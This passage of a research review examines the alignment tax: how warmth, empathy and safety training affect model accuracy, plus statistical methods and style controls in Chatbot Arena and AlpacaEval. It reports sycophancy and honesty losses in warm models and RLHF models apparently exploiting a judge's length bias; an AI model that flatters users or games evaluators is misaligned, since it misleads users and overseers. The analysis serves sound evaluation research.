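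The conclusion that warmth added little looks right for these models and tests. A researcher who had compared only the original and warm versions of Qwen3-8B would have reported that warmth lowered the coding score by 13 points, but the same conversations without the warmth lowered it by the same amount. Individual scores are less reliable, because HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 3 points is about five problems, and Shi and colleagues report one score per setting without a margin of error.

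### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training on ShareGPT conversations did almost no harm, while no-tone training on ShareGPT conversations did a lot. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference is the amount of training. The later study, by Shi and colleagues, trained models on 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained theirs on 1,617 twice. Shi and colleagues therefore used about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and twice the learning rate. More training gives a model more opportunity to lose old skills as new ones overwrite them.

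Model size may matter as much. All of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion parameters, whereas the smallest model that Ibrahim and colleagues tested with a cold control had 32 billion. Ibrahim and colleagues' only 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and it had no cold control. The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest, because both are consistent with small models losing general ability when fine-tuned on chat data.

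The studies also produced their replies differently. In the first, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies. In the second, the no-tone replies were the old ChatGPT answers, while a language model had rewritten the warm ones. Rewriting might have improved the answers as well as making them warmer, which would hide some of any harm caused by warmth. Asking the same model to paraphrase the replies without changing their tone would have tested this.

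The studies probably differ most in their tests. Ibrahim and colleagues turned MedQA's multiple-choice questions into conversational ones that the models answered freely, and a lenient judge marked the answers to all four tests. Shi and colleagues used the multiple-choice format for MedQA and TruthfulQA and scored TriviaQA by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. The warm models in the first study also kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, while their free-text answers got worse. Based on either study, we would therefore expect warmth to leave multiple-choice MedQA scores unchanged.

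The GSM8K results are especially hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues report a starting score of 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model when it wrote out its working. The model may often have skipped the working in Shi and colleagues' tests, because an example prompt in their paper requires the answer as a bare number in a fixed data format and the standard system prompt calls for concision. Replacing that system prompt with a long, warm one raised the score to 64.6%, which fits this explanation. The fall from 39% to 25% could then mean that the model wrote out even less working, not that its arithmetic got worse. The DeepSeek model's fall from 82% to 55% is more serious because it started from a normal score. But that model depends on long reasoning, and training on ordinary chat replies may have taught it to reason less.

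The same system prompt also tells the model to leave out emotional language and pleasantries. Shi and colleagues apparently used it when they tested the retrained models, since the original Llama's scores match its scores under this prompt on ten of the 11 tests. The warm models still scored much higher for empathy on counselling questions, so some warmth remained. Even so, it is odd to test for the harms of warmth with a prompt that discourages it.

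Shi and colleagues also never tested factual questions from users who had already stated a wrong answer, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest losses. Their sycophancy test uses opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, most of which have no agreed answer. The original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase sycophancy.

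Some of the later study's own results are hard to attribute to distribution shift. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm system prompts, without any training, its GSM8K score fell with each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. Under the warmest-sounding prompt from the earlier study, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though exact-match scoring may exaggerate that loss. The same prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's Medical-o1 score from 43.4% to 21.7%. Coding scores on HumanEval, however, rose from 68.7% to 83.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 43.1% to 56.1% for Llama. GPT-4o-mini also scored 83.9% with a prompt that put accuracy first, so the gain probably came from dropping the terse baseline prompt.

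The two studies are best read as evidence about different losses of accuracy. The no-tone control shows that a drop in mathematics, coding or multiple-choice scores after warmth training is weak evidence that warmth caused it, especially in a small model. The warm and cold training of Qwen-32B and Llama-70B differed only in tone, so the gap between their results shows that tone affects free-text factual answers. It is unclear how much of that gap is harm from warmth and how much is benefit from coldness. Testing no-tone versions of those larger models on the original free-text questions would answer this, but neither study did so.

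### Training data that resembles the tests

If distribution shift causes the damage, training data that better match the tests should prevent it. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of datasets they also used for testing, including GSM8K, LogiQA, MedQA and Medical-o1. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other with an adaptive tone.

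Over the same 21 results, warm training now lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points, down from 5.6, and adaptive training lowered them by 1.6. The largest single drop for a warm model was 6 points, for Qwen3-8B on Medical-o1.

Training on the tests' own question types could offset a loss that would still appear elsewhere. Tests that contributed no training examples are a useful check on this, and the results there were also good. The warm models lost at most 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, and Llama gained 7 on HumanEval. But the new dataset was less than a third the size of the old one, so the models may have forgotten less because they trained less. There was also no version of the dataset without the warm tone, so the tone's effect can't be isolated.

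Adaptive tone did not clearly protect accuracy. Llama's HumanEval score fell by 11 points with adaptive training, and warm training matched or beat adaptive training on TruthfulQA and MedQA in all three models. Adaptive training did better on honesty. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered the score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek, while adaptive training changed it by −8, +20 and −6. The test has only 125 prompts and its scores swing widely, but the adaptive model was more honest than the warm one in all three pairs. Since both were trained on the same prompts, this is some evidence that uniform warmth has a cost, although the study was meant to show that it doesn't.

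### Factual questions in emotional messages

Shi and colleagues also built a benchmark called EMOFACT to study emotional users. They took 1,664 questions from their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, producing 13,312 versions without changing the correct answers.

In this experiment, emotional messages did not reduce the warm models' accuracy more than the original models'. Across the seven accuracy tests, they lowered the original Llama's average by 0.7 points and the warm Llama's by 0.6. For DeepSeek, the losses were 3.1 and 1.3 points. This may not contradict the earlier finding about sadness, because the warm models here were the ones trained on test-like data, which had lost little accuracy to begin with. Shi and colleagues didn't run the ShareGPT-trained models on EMOFACT, and none of the added sentences stated a false belief.

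The biggest loss was in the original Llama, which had no warmth training. Its score on Medical-o1 dropped from 43% to 17% when the emotional sentence came after the question, but barely changed when it came before. The model sometimes responded to the distress by recommending crisis services without answering the medical question. A grader marks that as wrong, but it is a different failure from telling a sad user something false. The warm version lost only 5 points when the emotional sentence came after the question.

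### Warmth as a reward

The experiments so far in this section concern imitation or instructions. In the most direct test of stylistic reward hacking through warmth, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to be more empathetic. This was a single run, reported in an appendix to their paper.

The training prompts were 3,000 emotional messages, each with a description of the user and the situation. The model wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. Another language model scored the result on three points: whether the analysis understood the user, whether the reply expressed itself warmly, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores,

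$$R_{\mathrm{empathy}} = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}.$$

The harmonic mean drops sharply when any one score is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75, so a gushing reply that misreads the user earns less than it would under simple averaging. The full reward also included a penalty for answers longer than 768 tokens and a smaller term in which the judge rated qualities such as clarity, objectivity and accuracy without a reference answer.

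After 500 training steps, the empathy score on counselling questions had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The other results were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 45% | 49% |
| LogiQA | 50% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| Medical-o1 | 36% | 35% |
| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |

Performance in mathematics and coding did not suffer, as one might expect when the reward applied only to emotional messages. The 6-point fall on TriviaQA is the main sign of damage to factual accuracy. With 500 questions, a fall that large is at the edge of what chance could produce, and exact-match scoring may again explain some of it. The fall on MASK could easily be due to chance.

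The run shows that rewarding empathy need not make a model worse at mathematics or coding, but a single run offers limited reassurance. The empathy gain was modest, much smaller than the gains from warm SFT on ShareGPT in two of the three models. Shi and colleagues also tested the trained model under the prompt that forbids pleasantries, and again without users who state false beliefs. The extra reward terms may have discouraged the kind of warmth that does harm, and a commercial reward model trained on users' votes has no such safeguards by default.

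### Other ways to change a model's character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used preference training to give models a character. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a "loving" assistant that validates feelings and offers gentle support. A larger model wrote replies in character, and the researchers used DPO to train three smaller models to prefer those replies to their own ordinary ones. They then trained the smaller models on conversations with themselves and on essays about their own character.

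With one exception, the loving persona did little harm to scores on five standard benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B lost between 0.5 and 2.2 points on each, and Gemma-3-4B gained on three of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA. A "flourishing" persona, designed to tell users hard truths, lowered the same model's score to 47.9%, so something common to the two personas or to the training method is a better explanation than warmth.

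These five benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model never writes a reply. They can detect lost knowledge but not a reluctance to disappoint someone. None is a dedicated test of mathematics or coding. The results are consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models keep their scores on standard tests, but they don't show whether the loving models gave worse answers in conversation.

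Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, strengthened or suppressed particular neurons while models ran, which changed the models' personalities without training. They produced high and low versions of the "Big Five" personality traits. Agreeableness is the trait closest to warmth, and the agreeable models scored an average of 6.5 points higher than the disagreeable ones across models and tests.

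That doesn't mean agreeableness improves reasoning, because disagreeable steering may simply have interfered more with the neurons. In the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personas lowered average scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and raised them on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Since opposite personalities had the same effect, the likely cause is the interference, much as the no-tone control pointed to fine-tuning. The effects on reasoning also nearly disappeared in the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from small models to the much larger ones most people use.

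## Measuring capability before and after preference training

Measuring an alignment tax doesn't identify its cause, as the no-tone control in the warmth experiments showed. The measured size can also be misleading, because scores depend on the prompt, the scoring rule, the number of questions and when training stopped.

### From InstructGPT to GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues reported some of the best-known losses in capability in 2022, when they compared GPT-3 with the InstructGPT models they had trained from it. The table shows results for their largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, and DROP consists of questions that involve counting or comparing figures in a passage. The team ran each test with and without worked examples in the prompt. Scores are out of 100 and measure overlap with reference answers.

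| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |

The RLHF model scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-3 on all of these benchmarks, although mixing pretraining text into RLHF removed much of this gap. Other scores rose. For instance, the share of TruthfulQA answers counted as true went from 28% to 76%.

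The SFT model's DROP score depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples it scored almost 12 points below GPT-3, but with four worked examples it did slightly better than GPT-3. It evidently still had the skill but needed examples of the kind of answer the test required. Even with examples, the RLHF model remained 7.5 points behind GPT-3 on DROP and 17.8 behind on SQuADv2.

Some of the remaining loss could still come from the scoring. Both tests use F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave):

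$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that gives just those three words gets an F1 score of 100. If it writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", recall is still perfect, but only 3 of the 12 words match the reference, so F1 is 40. RLHF could therefore lower F1 simply by teaching a model to answer in full sentences, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how often this happened.

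OpenAI's next comparison, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), was more reassuring. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Scores on individual exams changed much more, with microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7% and chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7%. The microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four more mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. The score on the largest exam, which has 1,080 medical questions, fell by 3.2 points, but the average gives that exam the same weight as a 25-question mathematics contest. Weighting every question equally turns the 0.3-point gain into a loss of about 0.2 points.

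The average barely changed by either calculation, which is good evidence that RLHF left GPT-4's ability to choose the right option largely intact. It is only weak evidence about free-form answers, which OpenAI didn't compare because its way of collecting them probably favoured the model that was better at following instructions.

In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave two raw pretrained models less than 3% of the available marks, far below the same models' scores after post-training. The raw models answered every question but rarely supplied the analysis it called for. They also had different prompts and output limits from the post-trained models. Using the raw models as the "before" models would make the alignment tax look hugely negative. A model that already follows instructions is a better starting point for free-form tests.

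Comparisons of benchmark scores before and after preference training give mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO raised one instruction-tuned model's scores on four of six standard benchmarks and lowered the other two by 2.7 and 2.2 points.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Much recent work on the alignment tax concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SFT to teach one such model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. They trained two versions, each on 1,000 examples. One set of examples had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long and varied reasoning. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics competition (AIME), difficult science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics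 problems (MATH500), along with the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

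Training on short refusals lowered the model's average accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points. The AIME figures are rough, because the fall from 40.0% to 13.3% is a drop from 12 correct answers to 4, but the losses on MATH500 are too large to be due to chance.

In safety training, these models learned by imitation to refuse certain requests. They weren't rewarded for longer, warmer or more confident answers, so we can't infer from the 31-point safety tax how much a preference for verbose answers would reduce accuracy.

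The experiment is still relevant to style because the two sets of refusals had very different effects. Repeating the same brief reasoning 1,000 times may have taught the model to think less about everything, including mathematics. But the short refusals also made the model much safer, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Brevity alone may not explain the difference, either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

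Results from two other models suggest that some of the tax has little to do with safety. After SafeChain training, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA but became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect that this model lost less because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled its usual output. Shi and colleagues explain the losses after warmth training in a similar way. The experiment didn't test this explanation by also training the models on harmless conversations in the same two formats.

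A definition of the tax can assume, without showing it, that training caused the loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance after safety training and attributes the whole fall to that training. It counts any rise in performance as zero tax, which makes the average tax too high when scores are noisy. Suppose training has no effect, but chance raises half the scores by 3 points and lowers the other half by 3 points. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.5 points because the gains count as zero.

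The order of the training data can also affect scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests another treatment, adding selected writing about AI to a model's pretraining data. It reports average losses of 2 to 4 points on capability tests, with MMLU largely unchanged, but notes that reshuffling the data may have caused some of the change.

### Why similar scores don't prove that a skill survived

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 75 afterwards. Nine answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. With $b$ answers lost and $c$ gained out of $n$, the standard error of the change is

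$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,},$$

or about 3.6 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 2. Because it includes zero, a researcher would report no significant difference, and readers might conclude that the training was harmless.

If the model had lost 90 answers and gained 40 on a test of 1,000 questions, the estimated loss would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from 2.8 to 7.2. The small test has too few questions to distinguish a loss of this size from chance.

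Equivalence testing avoids this mistake by requiring positive evidence that a skill was preserved. It is a standard way to check that two versions of a medicine behave alike. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable change, $\delta$, then tries to rule out both a loss and a gain of that size. The usual procedure is TOST, or "two one-sided tests". At the 5% level, it establishes equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

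In the 100-question example, the 90% interval runs from −10.9 to +0.9 points, so a test with a limit of 5 points fails. The test could still fail if the two scores were identical. If six answers had changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, the model would score 80 both times, but the interval would run from −5.7 to +5.7. In that case, 100 questions would be too few to show that the skill had stayed within 5 points of its earlier level.

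Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

### Three tasks after training on verbose answers

In the DPO experiment, Yuan used equivalence testing as the main measure of capability. The experiment is closer to style training than the safety experiments are, because most of its preference pairs favoured an analytical answer of roughly 200 words over a degraded version about half as long. The other 171 pairs matched a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool.

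The three tests each had 160 questions about company filings. In the extraction task, the model had to copy a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date into a short record. The JSON task required a tool call giving a tool's name and arguments in a fixed data format. In the routing task, the correct response was one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

Yuan trained the model eight times from the same SFT checkpoint, with different random seeds, and set the limit at 5 points before the final runs. A task passed if its 90% interval was within that limit both across runs and across questions, and if at least seven of the eight runs were individually within it. Two of the runs repeated pilot runs whose results were already known, but excluding them didn't change any verdict.

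| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 pp | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Preserved |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 pp | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 pp | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not preserved |

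Extraction passed easily. The JSON result is less clear. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is probably real, but the interval across questions extends just past 5 points. The model lost 45 correct answers over the eight runs, 28 of them on the same five questions. Eight runs on 160 questions therefore provide much less information than 1,280 separate questions would, and ignoring the repetition would have made the interval too narrow.

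The routing runs all got worse, but their final scores ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. A researcher who trained only once might have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

The result also depended on when Yuan tested the model. Mean routing accuracy was 85% after 20 of the 180 training steps, 59% at a checkpoint around the middle and 64% at the end. The late recovery came from better formatting. The share of responses that were labels the model had made up, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, fell from almost 20% at the middle checkpoint to 11% at the end. Valid but incorrect labels kept increasing, from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end.

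Ouyang and colleagues also found that the result depends on when in training a model is tested. When they trained a small InstructGPT model for twice the usual time, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### The proposed link to output format

Yuan notes that the losses seem to be larger for tasks whose output differs more from the long prose that the training favoured. Routing had the largest loss in all eight runs, and its output is a single label, which is about as far from a 200-word analysis as an answer can be. If the link is real, training a chatbot to be more verbose could damage the short, exact outputs that other software relies on, even if its essays remain accurate.

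The evidence for this is thin. Three tasks can be ranked in only six ways, so a guess would have a one-in-six chance of matching the order. Performance on extraction also held up, although the task requires a short record that looks nothing like an essay. Tool calls got worse despite having 171 training pairs of their own. Extraction may have had another advantage, because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and filing section as one of the preference pairs.

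The training data also make ordinary forgetting a plausible cause of the routing loss. The earlier SFT stage included 130 examples of routing labels, but the preference pairs contained none, so the model may have lost a recently learned skill because it was no longer being trained on it.

The shorter answers had lost facts as well as words, so the model could also have learned to prefer better content. There was also no run without the extra SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether the damage came from the preference comparison or from imitating the long answers. Yuan acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that format caused the losses.

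### Strict and tolerant scoring

At the middle checkpoint, the model had started to write the section number as "1" where the reference answer said "Item 1", which made extraction seem to have collapsed too. When Yuan required an exact match with the reference answer, average accuracy was 61.6%. It was 98.8% once the scorer treated the two forms as the same. In the first run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were of this kind, and all 69 had the correct company and date.

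Researchers can hide a real loss if they keep relaxing the scoring rules until the scores look good. Yuan wrote the tolerant rule after seeing the problem in a pilot run, then froze it before the final eight runs, six of which used new seeds. This is a reasonable safeguard, although nobody outside the project timestamped the plan.

The right amount of tolerance depends on how people will use the output. A person reading "1" would probably understand which section it meant, but a program that looks up "Item 1" might find nothing. At the end of training, about 9% of extraction answers still passed only under the tolerant rule, so the finding that extraction survived probably depends on that rule. Reporting both scores would let developers see whether they need to retrain the model or just add a line of code that standardizes section numbers.

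### Designing a better comparison

A study of style training needs a style-neutral control, and Yuan's data could provide one. A researcher could put the missing facts back into the shorter answers, so that both answers in each pair make the same claims. One model would then learn to prefer the longer answers, while the control would train on pairs of equal length about the same filings. If $S$ is a test score, the effect of the style preference is

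$$(S_{\text{style}} - S_{\text{start}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{start}}) = S_{\text{style}} - S_{\text{control}}.$$

If routing fell by 30 points in the first model and 26 in the control, the preference for length would account for only 4 points of the drop. Both models would need several training runs with different seeds, because a single pair of runs could easily differ by more than 4 points by chance. Yuan's routing scores varied by 28 points between identical training runs.

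Each test question should appear in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm kept their MMLU scores while their free-form answers got worse. A free-form test alone would not have shown whether the models had lost the knowledge.

The researcher should also check whether a better prompt restores the lost accuracy. For routing, this could mean adding a worked example of each of the five labels. If the trained model then matched the starting model, developers could avoid the loss without retraining. The starting model must get the same prompt, because worked examples can help it too. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples and 35.3 with them, while InstructGPT's RLHF model scored 27.8 with them. Comparing the RLHF model's score with examples to GPT-3's score without them would miss the 7.5-point gap between the two models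 when both get examples.

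## Separating style from content in votes, judges and benchmarks

Many requests, such as those for a letter of complaint or advice about a job offer, have no answer key. Developers compare models on these requests using human votes or an LLM judge's verdicts, and style affects both. To account for this, evaluators can either collect ordinary votes and estimate what the results would have been if the answers had matched in style, or rewrite answers so that style and content vary independently.

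### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMArena, called Chatbot Arena in 2024 and now Arena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each score, written $\beta$ here, measures the strength of a model rather than of a single answer. Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and one unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 points.

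To add style, suppose that an answer's appeal to voters is its model's strength plus a bonus for features such as length. Only the difference between the two answers affects the vote, so

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big),$$

where $z$ lists the differences in style and $\gamma$ lists how much each one matters. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, $z$ is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, then rescaled so that the features are comparable. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before rescaling) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

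A logistic regression fits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the votes. The style-controlled ranking then uses only $\beta$, as if every pair of answers had matched in style. The regression can separate the two effects because answer lengths vary from vote to vote and all pairs of models share the same $\gamma$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Models A and B meet 1,000 times, and A usually writes more.

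| Votes where | Number | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All votes | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $z$ be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The fit then requires

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.405, \qquad \beta_A - \beta_B - \gamma = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.201.$$

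Solving these gives $\beta_A - \beta_B = 0.102$ and $\gamma = 0.303$. If the answers were equally long, A would win about 52.6% of votes instead of 57%, and its lead would shrink from 49 Elo points to 18.

In the August 2024 fit, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an advantage of one standard deviation in length turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning. The same advantage in lists adds less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers also contain more lists. The effect of a style feature left out of the regression can therefore show up in the coefficients of the remaining features or in the strengths of the models.

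The table shows how the controls changed some models' overall ranks in 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control, although length had the larger coefficient in the combined fit. A model's rank depends on both how unusual its style is and how much voters care about that style. LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. The 2024 ranks allowed ties, and many models had similar scores, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Arena now gives each model a unique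 rank and a range of plausible ranks.

### Tone, waiting time and current practice

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, though this raw figure isn't adjusted for model or length. In the regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, both small compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attributed to users asking the chatbot to insult them.

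With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's fall is unsurprising because Meta had customized that version to suit human preferences, according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025).

In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would go back to ranking without style control, because style affected votes on search answers differently. Style control was evidently the default for ordinary chat by then. Arena still maintained a style-controlled text table in 2026, when a user complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that it lacked a recent Gemini model. Outsiders can try their own controls, since LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the ranking code with a style-control example and Arena publishes a fraction of its votes.

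Arena now uses the same regression to adjust for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same developer had made the model used earlier in the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias.

In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks. It uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. These signals may depend less on attractive prose, but they can be wrong in other ways. In October Arena replaced its score for command-line errors because the old rules counted some correct tests as failures and gave no credit to a model that made no errors.

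Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a rival leaderboard, controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first to fourth. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with more careful thought.

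### Removing length from an automatic judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also a GPT-4 model. The model's score is its average chance of winning. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this score was easy to raise. When they asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

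Their correction predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, with $d_x$ as the difficulty. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_m$ is how much length matters in comparisons involving model $m$. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less, so a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of two as 0.96. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

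With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1 was still sensitive to the prompt, going from 18.2% to 30.3%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while open models trained with RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

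The length correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at full length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high for answers that were mostly fragments.

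Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The rise could be partly chance, since it rests on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. More importantly, the comparison used Arena's ordinary ranking, months before LMSYS introduced style control, and Arena's voters also favoured long answers. The corrected judge agrees better with those voters, probably because GPT-4 had overvalued length even more than they did, but this doesn't show that the remaining preferences are about accuracy.

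### Changing style and content separately

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The table gives Elo ratings for five of the versions.

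| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

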